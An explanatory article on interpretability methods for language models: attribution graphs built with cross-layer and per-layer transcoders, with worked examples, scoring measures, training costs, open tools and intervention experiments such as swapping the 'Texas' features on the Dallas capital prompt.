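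The method subtracts the average logit because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a feature raised every logit by 2, the probabilities would not change, so the feature should get no credit for the choice of "dag". After the subtraction, its edge to "dag" is zero.

The edges into the output node add up to this adjusted logit, so each edge is one contributor's direct share of it. This extends the direct logit attribution used in GPT-2 from individual features to everything that feeds the final position, including token embeddings and errors. Some shares are negative, so a single contributor's share can exceed the total.

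A feature with a large share could raise "dag" and "daq" by the same amount, so its share does not show that it favours "dag" over a particular competitor. Users of *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for making these graphs, can instead attribute the difference between two logits, where such a feature's equal effects cancel out.

The library finds all the edges into a target node with one backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training, so it does not have to list the possible routes one by one. It starts the pass by placing the target's encoder or unembedding vector where the target reads the stream. The pass produces a vector at every earlier layer and position. The weight of the edge from a source node is the dot product of that vector with what the source writes there, or the sum of these dot products if the source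 writes to several layers.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), attribution with this method took from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. The researchers limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

### A graph small enough to check by hand

Consider an imaginary two-layer model whose residual stream has only two dimensions. It has no normalization and a single attention head, in layer 1. The prompt has two tokens, with embeddings (4, 0) and (0, 1). At token 2, the head attends only to token 1, and its matrices halve whatever it copies. The first MLP at token 2 therefore reads

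(0, 1) + ½ × (4, 0) = (2, 1)

The remaining nodes are all at token 2:

- Feature F1, in layer 1, has encoder vector (1, 1). Its decoder vectors are (0, 1) for layer 1 and (1, 0) for layer 2.
- Feature F2, in layer 2, has encoder vector (0, 1) and decoder vector (2, 0).
- The error node in layer 1 carries (1, −2). The transcoder reproduces layer 2 perfectly, so there is no error there.
- The output node reads the final stream with the vector (1, 1).

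F1 has a pre-activation of 2 + 1 = 3, which is above its threshold. In layer 1 it writes 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3). Adding this and the error to the stream gives (2, 1) + (0, 3) + (1, −2) = (3, 2), so F2 has an activation of 2. In layer 2, F1 writes (3, 0) and F2 writes (4, 0). The final stream is (10, 2), and the logit is 12.

Each column of the table shows how the edges into one node add up:

| Source | Edge to F1 | Edge to F2 | Edge to the logit |
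|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error, layer 1 | none | −2 | −1 |
| F1 | none | 3 | 6 |
| F2 | none | none | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The edge from F1 to the logit sums over both of F1's decoder vectors. F1 has an activation of 3, and each decoder vector has a dot product of 1 with the output vector, so the edge is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The edge from F1 to F2 includes only the layer 1 decoder vector, because F2 reads the stream before F1 writes in layer 2.

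Token 1 affects F2 only indirectly, by activating F1. The error node lowers the input to F2 by 2, and the graph cannot show why.

A node's direct share can also differ from the effect of removing it. Removing F1 takes away the 6 it contributes directly to the logit. It also lowers F2's input from 2 to −1, which switches F2 off and removes another 4, so the logit drops from 12 to 2. Multiplying the weights along the path would have predicted an indirect loss of 6, because F2's input falls by 3 and F2 adds 2 to the logit per unit of activation. The indirect loss is only 4 because F2's activation starts at 2 and cannot go below 0. Direct effects on a node's input are exactly linear, but effects that pass through another feature depend on that feature's threshold.

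### From features to labels

To interpret the real graph, an analyst has to work out what each feature does, mainly by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose logits it directly raises or lowers.

Features close to the input or output are the easiest to label. One that is active at "Digital" responds strongly to "digital" and to related words like "digitize", so its label is "digital". Another activates on many different tokens that come just before "dag", as in "Aquadag", a type of coating, and "Riksdag", the Swedish parliament. It also raises the logit of "dag" more than that of any other token. Its label is therefore "say dag", although most of the examples have nothing to do with acronyms.

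Features in the middle layers are harder to label. One activates on the first letter or two of many different unfinished acronyms after an opening bracket, and Ameisen and colleagues label it as continuing an acronym. Another activates at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D. A third seems to suppress acronyms, but its examples have so little in common that the label is tentative. The researchers sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

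Many features play nearly the same role on a given prompt. Three features at "Digital", for example, respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. For this acronym, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers group them into a supernode and treat them as one unit.

The researchers form supernodes by grouping features that activate in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to examine. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Supernodes vary a lot in size. The one for tokens beginning with D has six features, while the one for tokens with A in second place has one.

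The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average over the features in the target group. Each feature's value is the sum of its normalised edges from the source group, and features that receive more of their input from outside their own group get more weight.

The researchers group the features by hand and acknowledge that the grouping is subjective. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or connections, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. The diagrams also omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, and the paper does not measure how much of the prediction the remaining supernodes explain.

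### Reading the acronym graph

The simplified graph has three main paths, one for each word that contributes a letter. Features at "Digital" activate "say D_" features at the final "n", which promote tokens starting with D. Features at "Analytics" activate "say _A" features there, and features at "Group" activate "say _G" features, where an underscore stands for any letter. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the "n", and MLP layers there amplify it. The letter features then activate the "say DAG" features, partly through features for the combination "DA", and the "say DAG" features raise the logit of "dag".

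Other features with positive edges to the logit represent being inside an acronym and having an N at its start. These fit the task, since the model has to continue the acronym instead of starting an ordinary word, and it must not repeat the N.

The interactive version of the graph lists the inputs to individual features, so readers can check the diagram against them. One feature in layer 15 promotes tokens such as "da" and "ada" and activates in acronyms like "ERDA". The total weights of its main groups of inputs follow. The paper gives no unit for these weights, so only their relative sizes are informative.

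| Inputs to the "DA" feature | Number of nodes | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Features for "Analytics" | 4 | 0.25 |
| Features for "Digital" | 3 | 0.16 |
| Say "D_" features | 3 | 0.11 |
| Error nodes | 5 | 0.10 |
| Say "_A" feature | 1 | 0.04 |
| Features for "Group" | 3 | −0.01 |

The pattern fits the label well, since "Digital" and "Analytics" both contribute strongly and "Group" contributes almost nothing. But the words contribute more through direct edges than through the letter features, so the sequence from word to letter to combination is only part of the process. The error nodes contribute about as much as the say "D_" features, and that part of the input is unexplained.

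The "say dag" feature in layer 16 receives positive input from features for all three letters and for "DA". Its strongest input, however, is a negative one from a layer 1 feature for an "n" at the start of a word (−0.153, compared with 0.068 for the largest positive input). Perhaps this feature counts against an acronym because an "n" usually begins an ordinary word, but the graph alone cannot confirm that. The simplified diagram leaves out this negative input.

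An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and Ameisen and colleagues tested this one by changing features in that model. When they suppressed the "Group" features, for example, the model switched to other completions containing "DA".

The acronym is also a favourable case, because it came from a set of simple prompts that the researchers used while developing the method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

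The word "National" is almost absent from the acronym graph and has minimal influence on the logit. A feature for it contributes just 0.011 to the "say dag" feature. This may be partly because its initial is already in the prompt, so "dag" contains no letter from it. But the model still has to match the N to "National" and take the next letter from "Digital".

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads look. If so, its role is hidden in the frozen attention patterns.

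## One analogy, two kinds of transcoder

The acronym graph used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), but the same procedure works with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Ameisen and colleagues trained both kinds for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features each, and used both to build graphs for the same prompts. One prompt is the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark".

### A chain of Copenhagen features

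The PLT graph for this prompt contains a path of length seven of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replace the whole chain.

Ameisen and colleagues call this repetition amplification and link it to the growth of the residual stream. In many models, the stream's vectors get much longer from layer to layer. Normalization scales them back before each layer reads them, which shrinks older content by the same factor. A Copenhagen signal of length 1 is a tenth as long as a stream vector of length 10, but only a hundredth as long as one of length 100. For the signal to remain usable in later layers, earlier layers have to keep strengthening it. PLTs need a separate feature for each layer that does so, while a single CLT feature can write to all of those layers.

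The average path length from a token to the logit is 3.7 with PLTs and 2.3 with the CLT. The paper lists these numbers beside links to the two analogy graphs, so they probably describe this prompt alone. Paths are also shorter on average with CLTs across a larger set of prompts.

The shorter graph is easier to read because the analyst doesn't have to recognise seven nodes as one idea and group them. It is also less fragile, whereas if a PLT has no feature for one step of the chain, the analyst cannot trace the signal any further back.

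However, the collapse can hide real steps. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Suppose the original model works this way and something erases the Copenhagen signal halfway through. The later layers would stop amplifying it, but the CLT's layer 1 feature would keep writing to them. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT would be mechanistically unfaithful in that case. Later work on small networks with a known algorithm has shown that collapsing can mislead.

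The two kinds of transcoder seem about equally faithful on average. When the researchers perturbed a feature and compared the effects with those in the original model, the directions of the effects matched about as well for PLTs as for CLTs. PLTs had smaller errors one layer later, but the errors of the largest PLTs then built up slightly faster.

### Influence

Comparing graphs requires a measure of how much one node matters to another through all the paths between them. An edge weight covers only the direct effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target:

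M(t, s) = |A(s→t)| / Σᵤ |A(u→t)|

The inputs to each node now add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the values along it. The matrix M holds the paths with one step, M² those with two, and so on, which gives the influence matrix

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because an attribution graph has no loops. If a graph has several output nodes, the method averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

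A simple example graph has one token, one feature, one logit and two error nodes. The logit gets 0.6 of its input from the feature and 0.4 from one error node. The feature gets 0.75 of its input from the token and 0.25 from the other error node.

| Node | Calculation | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Token | 0.6 × 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Error node feeding the logit | 0.4 | 0.40 |
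| Error node feeding the feature | 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.15 |

The token and the two error nodes have no inputs, so every path starts at one of them, and their influences add up to 1.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of an effect. If a node has two inputs of +5 and −5, they cancel out, yet each counts as half of the influence on that node. A high influence therefore shows that a node is involved, but not whether it helped or hindered the prediction.

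To check the influence measure, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off their features one at a time, and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence values was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activations did. The researchers held attention patterns fixed, so the test does not cover effects that come from changing those patterns.

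### Replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the logit that comes from tokens rather than error nodes. In the small graph it is 0.45. Only paths that run entirely through features count, so the score excludes influence that enters through an error node at any point.

The completeness score gives partial credit. It takes the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, and averages these shares with each node weighted by its influence on the logit. The logit itself has a weight of 1. In the example, the share is 0.6 for the logit and 0.75 for the feature, which has a weight of 0.6:

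(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.66

Ameisen and colleagues list scores for both kinds of transcoder:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures most likely come from one pair of graphs rather than being averages. The paper lists them beside links to the graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". It separately plots the averages over its 260-prompt dataset. CLTs also do better on those averages, and the researchers report that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change of method.

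Path length can explain most of why the replacement scores are so far apart when the completeness scores are nearly equal. If 80% of every node's input comes from tokens and features, a path with two steps keeps 0.8² = 64% of its influence free of errors, while a path with four steps keeps 0.8⁴ = 41%. Shorter paths therefore raise the replacement score even if the transcoder is no more accurate at any single step. The score would also rise if the CLT skipped steps that the original model really takes, so it doesn't measure faithfulness.

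### Independent comparisons

In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI, repeated the comparison on open models. On GPT-2 small, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs with roughly the same number of parameters and the same sparsity. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, but PLTs were not dramatically worse.

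Skip transcoders, which add a linear connection from input to output, looked like a way to get the same benefit with little extra compute. On GPT-2 they reduced the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score, although they had some advantage over plain PLTs on Llama. The researchers suspect that the linear connection carries errors from earlier layers forward. Everything the connection transmits can help lower the reconstruction error, but the replacement score includes only what came from features.

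Training more directly for good output did not help either. The same group fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions more like GPT-2's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimising the replacement score itself gave unstable and noisy results. Reconstruction error therefore remains the usual training target.

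One of the participating companies, Goodfire, used CLTs to revisit the greater-than task with a war that starts in 1711. Some features were useful only in a narrow range. For example, one was active when the start year ended in a number close to 11, and promoted larger end years. Other features promoted larger numbers whatever the start year. Another promoted even end years after odd start years, which seems useless for this task. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from the pressure towards sparsity in training, so we may learn little about GPT-2 from it.

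### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They first rank the nodes by their influence on the logit and keep the top ones until they account for a set share of the total influence, 80% by default. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by its target's influence, and keep the top edges that make up 98% of the total score. Pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

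The paper gives an example for another invented acronym. Removed nodes count as errors here, so completeness falls as pruning becomes stricter:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, but going down to 55 lowers completeness by another 0.13. The researchers chose the default by hand as a compromise. In the 55-node graph, nearly a third of the input to the important nodes is missing or unexplained.

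An analyst can make the graph smaller by training a sparser transcoder or by pruning more heavily. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two works best. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the excess.

### Training methods in late 2026

Researchers can control sparsity only indirectly with JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs. They set a penalty and find out at the end of training how many features are active. The alternative, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the others to zero. Its simplest version for CLTs keeps the same number of features in every layer, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others.

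*Cross-Layer TopK*, from a team led by ByteDance researchers in November 2026, removes that restriction. For each token, the method ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top K. It ranks each feature by its activation multiplied by the combined length of its decoder vectors, which reflects how much the feature would write to the model.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They trained four CLTs with 32,768 features per layer on 3.2 billion tokens each. All four are cross-layer transcoders, and the main difference is how they select active features:

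| Selection method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers and tokens | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The new method has the best result in each of the last three columns, with 20% fewer active features than JumpReLU. It gives most of layers 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 features each, and gives the last layer fewer than one on average. Compared with using a fixed number per layer, this improves reconstruction in 27 layers and worsens it in the last nine.

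The comparison with JumpReLU is less clear than it looks in the table. The researchers also aimed for 360 active features with JumpReLU, but the penalty weakened near the target and training stalled at 452. 41% of the JumpReLU features had stopped activating, against about 3% with TopK. The penalty also differed from the one in Anthropic's original recipe, and Lindsey and colleagues found that JumpReLU gave the best CLTs for GPT-2. A better-tuned baseline might have come closer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a confound when researchers tune the training recipe on their own method.

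JumpReLU had the second-best replacement score despite having the largest reconstruction error of the four. It also had more active features, which give influence more ways to reach the logit without passing through an error node. Replacement scores are therefore hard to compare unless the transcoders are about equally sparse.

### What training costs

A CLT takes a lot of computing resources, mainly because its features have so many decoder vectors. For a 36-layer model with the same number of features in each layer, a CLT has 18.5 times as many decoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same total number of features.

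Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. Training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, on three times as many tokens, would take about 3,844 hours. They argue CLTs are still worth the compute because they need fewer features than PLTs to reach the same quality. With equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others.

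In a simple implementation, most of the computation is multiplying decoder vectors by zero. Because exactly 360 of 1.2 million features are active, *Cross-Layer TopK* reads only the decoder vectors for those features. This and a different way of dividing the decoder between GPUs cut the time for a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds. If each step processes 8,192 tokens, the full run of 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours on those GPUs, not counting the time to run Qwen.

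Storage is another obstacle, because training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer. Lindsey and colleagues put the requirement at more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers can compute the activations during training instead of storing them, or compress them. Draye and colleagues shrank the data for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to around 4 by using a lower-precision format, which introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error.

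### Open tools and dictionaries

Few research groups need to do this training themselves. The *circuit-tracer* library by Hanna and colleagues uses existing transcoders to compute, prune and display graphs and to run interventions. It loads the decoders from disk only when it uses them, which reduces the GPU memory required. Hanna and colleagues recommend 15 gigabytes for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers the same method without programming.

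By November 2025, the library worked with PLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ready-made CLTs were available only for the Gemma model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The choice has since widened:

- Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025, includes CLTs as well as the skip transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3. The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes CLTs that reconstruct all the MLP outputs of a model at once.
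- The ByteDance team has published the weights of its CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base.
- CLT-Forge is for groups that want to train their own. It covers training, automatic feature descriptions and a visual interface, and passes the finished CLT to *circuit-tracer*. Draye and colleagues used it to train a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

Good transcoders are still available for only some models. The largest public models with a full set have 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

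### Why match rates vary

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model, using the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 97% to 99% for PLTs on four Qwen3 models. The prompts differ too much for these figures to show that the PLTs are better.

A match depends on the gap between the original model's two most likely tokens. If their probabilities are 45% and 40%, a change of about 0.12 in the difference between their logits is enough to reverse the order. At 99% and 0.5%, it takes a change of about 5.3. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out most of the easy cases, whereas Mao and colleagues used fixed templates for an AI agent's memory system. In one of their three tasks, the model only has to choose between the commands ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE.

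The second result may also have a simpler cause. The divergence between the original and replacement predictions was below 0.003, compared with 0.20 to 0.33 for the GPT-2 replacement models without error terms. Mao and colleagues do not make clear whether they left the error terms in for this test. If they did, the predictions would match almost perfectly by construction, and rounding would probably explain the remaining mismatches.

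Graph scores probably depend on the choice of prompts as well. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama, and in their example prompt the model has to give the opposite of "large". The score of 0.617 for Qwen3-8B comes from 100 prompts selected to exclude common, repeated or highly predictable answers. The models and transcoders differ too, so the gap does not show which CLT is better.

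Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder scored well above a baseline of neurons whose weak activations had been removed. But Shabalin and Piotrowski, using another measure, found transcoders less faithful than neurons in the late layers of Gemma 3.

### Error nodes on unusual text

An average score can also hide the prompts on which a graph fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses it. In the graph, features related to refusal are active where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes. Since error nodes have no inputs, the analyst cannot tell from the graph how the model recognised the request as harmful.

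The researchers do not find this surprising, because a transcoder learns to predict MLP outputs on typical text and has seen little or nothing like this prompt. But disguised requests are among the cases that safety researchers most want to understand. Lindsey and colleagues report that the problem is more widespread, and that many graphs contain too many error nodes for the important circuits to be traced.

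Making a transcoder larger reduces its error only slowly. In the Qwen3 experiments, doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. The trend was measured on text of the same kind as the training data, so the improvement on scrambled text could be even smaller.

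## The capital of the state containing Dallas

A graph with few error nodes can still misrepresent the original model. To check it, researchers change features inside the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. The best-known example uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin".

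People usually work out the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data. Both would produce "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues looked for the intermediate step, Texas, in the attribution graph.

Their CLT has 30 million features, three times as many as the largest one for the 18-layer research model, but its normalised reconstruction error is nearly twice as high, at 21.7% according to Ameisen and colleagues. It also averages 235 active features per token, more than twice as many as the smaller CLT.

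After grouping the features into supernodes, Lindsey and colleagues could see several routes to the answer:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "Austin".
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "Austin".
- "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly, without going through the "Texas" features.

The graph therefore contains both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. Only experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself can show whether it also uses Texas as an intermediate step.

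### How an intervention works

The original model has MLP layers instead of transcoder features, so researchers change a feature by editing the MLP outputs. Suppose a feature has activation a and writes the decoder vector d_ℓ to layer ℓ. Multiplying its activation by M changes that layer's output from y_ℓ to

y_ℓ + (M − 1) × a × d_ℓ

Setting M = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting M = −1 reverses it. For an activation of 5, the reversal subtracts 10 times the decoder vector. To suppress a supernode, researchers apply the edit to all its features at once. To insert a feature that is not active on the prompt, they add its decoder vectors, scaled by an activation they choose.

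CLT features write to many layers, which makes it easy to count an effect twice. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, for example, some of layer 3's output may result from layer 2's output. Researchers who edited layer 2, let the change affect layer 3, and then made the layer 3 edit as well would overstate the feature's effect. Over many layers, this error could become large.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure called constrained patching:

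1. They run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers and calculate the edited MLP output for each layer in it from the recorded outputs.
3. They run the model again with these edited outputs fixed. After the end of the range, the MLP layers compute their outputs as usual from the changed residual stream.

The experiment holds the attention patterns at their recorded values. Like the graph, it therefore leaves out any effect the edit would have had on those patterns.

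MLP layers inside the range cannot respond to the edit, so knock-on effects begin only after the range's last layer. The range should be long enough to include most of what the feature writes, but end before the layers whose response the researchers want to see. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layers 13 and above, so the effect of suppressing them should level off before layer 13 and then weaken as the range extends towards the final layer. For each supernode in that example, the researchers used the range that lowered the answer's logit most.

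An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range after each change, so it includes knock-on effects there. But it uses the transcoder repeatedly, and errors can cascade. It also tests a graph's edges less precisely because more things change at once.

Researchers also have to choose the steering strength. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so they typically use negative multiples. Reversing the acronym's "say _A" supernode barely affected the answer, and the researchers had to multiply its activation by −5 to see an effect. The supernode contains only one feature, which influences the answer indirectly. Inserted features often need activations well above their usual values.

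Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to steer strongly because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. But strong steering can put the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce.

### Testing the Texas step

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results. They then suppressed one supernode at a time.

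Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. The model named other state capitals when the "Dallas" features were suppressed, and gave completions that were not capitals when the "say a capital" features were suppressed.

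Some of these results were almost certain in advance. An edge in the graph is a linear effect through fixed weights, and constrained patching uses the same weights within its range of layers. If the "Texas" features read the residual stream within that range, suppressing "Dallas" must affect them as the graph implies. The graph is more likely to be wrong about effects after that range, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

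Suppressing "Dallas" also cannot distinguish the two-step route from the shortcut. Both start at "Dallas", so suppressing it would make "Austin" less likely even if the "Texas" features had no effect.

Replacing the state features with another state's is a better test. When the prompt mentions Oakland instead of Dallas, the graph has the same structure, with "California" features leading to "Sacramento". The researchers suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

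A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this answer, and nothing in the prompt refers to California, so the later layers must have combined the inserted state with the request for a capital. Swapping in other places also changed the answer, but features for places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt.

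The swap shows that features for a state can determine the answer, but not how much of the original preference for "Austin" came through the "Texas" features and how much through the shortcut.

The 18-layer model combines two sources of information in a similar way when it completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% probability. In the graph, the words "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote sports in general, while the name leads to features for basketball. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode affected the answer strongly and the other supernode less, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

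### How well graphs predict interventions in general

The Dallas prompt is one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues selected for their paper. Ameisen and colleagues' tests on the 18-layer model give a better idea of how reliable attribution graphs are in general.

One comparison found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence and the effect of removing it. The researchers removed each feature over three layers, starting with its own, a range they call arbitrary. Because influence has no sign, the correlation does not show whether the graphs give the correct direction of an effect.

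Another test compares the local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to the residual stream of both models at a single token position, using a random direction, a feature's encoder vector, or the effect of altering an earlier feature. They consider the last of these the most realistic. They measured the effect at each later layer by subtracting the model's normal activations. If the replacement model were perfectly faithful, the effects would be the same in both models.

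One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two results was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart and have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The replacement model could therefore be getting the size of the effect about right but its direction partly wrong.

The disagreement grows over the following layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, while the size can be very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size, because the original model's normalization adjusts when the stream changes. The comparison also froze attention patterns in both models, so it leaves out any differences that changes in attention would add.

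Experiments such as the Dallas swap work well despite errors like these, partly because they are coarse tests. Researchers change a whole supernode, check whether other supernodes and the answer move in the expected direction, and typically report the range of layers with the largest effect.

If the graph is right about four features in a supernode and wrong about two, the total effect could still have the right sign. And if the researchers try ten ranges and report the only one that gives a clear effect, a wrong graph has ten chances to look right.

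An attribution graph implies much more than these experiments check. Ideally, it would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that the predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level. Researchers can run stricter checks on small networks whose algorithm they already know.

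### The same question in open models

Other groups have looked for the Texas step in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey and colleagues) describes a graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In this graph, "Texas" features lead to "say Austin" features, and other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic's model is therefore not the only one that combines a two-step route with a shortcut.

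They also warn against reading too much into an attribution graph, which they compare to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. The graph can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin on one prompt, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts about capitals in general.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original values, presumably those from the Oakland prompt. They applied the changes in layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the features involved to have an effect. The table shows the model's five most likely tokens before and after the swap, with a dash where a token was not among them:

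| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | – | 30.3% |
| San | – | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Texas | 4.1% | – |
| Fort | 3.6% | – |

"Sacramento" became the most likely answer, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But even with strong steering, it was less likely than "Austin" had been before the swap, and "Austin" kept a probability of 8.7%. That remaining probability could come from the direct path, which the swap leaves in place, or from "Texas" features that the researchers did not include. "San" is ambiguous because it could begin San Francisco or San Antonio, which is in Texas.

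A much larger test shows how much the results depend on the choice of features to steer. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried every swap between the 50 US states, 2,450 in total, on the same model with a public CLT of the same size. They let the attention patterns respond to the changes, so a successful swap is stronger evidence than one with frozen attention.

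The model gave the intended capital in 72.8% of the swaps. With the same number of random features from the same layers, the success rate was 0.7%.

For each swap, the researchers could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these, giving seven options. They counted a swap as successful if any option worked, and searched for a better steering strength if the default strength failed. They tested random features with the same options and search, so the search alone cannot explain the result. Changing all three groups, the default, was the best option in only 15% of cases. The best combination depended largely on the target state.

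This makes the result harder to interpret as evidence for two-step reasoning. If the answer followed the features for the state, changing those features alone should usually be enough to change it. But changing the features for the capital can promote the answer directly, so success with that option does not require an intermediate step. The 72.8% figure shows that the labels identify features with the expected effects, but it is weaker evidence of how the model normally finds a capital.

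Failed swaps are ambiguous too, because a model that uses an intermediate step may still not know the fact well enough for the swap to work. The researchers could rarely steer the model to the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska. They think this is probably because Gemma already gives these capitals low probabilities, and often does not name them even when the prompt asks for them.

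The success rate also varied by type of question. It was 77.8% for questions about the author of a book containing a given character, 41.7% for the founder of the company behind a product, and 18.9% for a painter's first name.

### Labelling graphs automatically

Annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so testing thousands of swaps requires automatic labels. Birardi and Paulo label a feature by running the model on a few additional prompts about related concepts and recording where the feature is most active. One feature peaks at "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the other prompts, it is also active at "as" and "the", and its highest activation comes just before the word "capital", so they label it "say capital" rather than treating it as a detector for the word "is".

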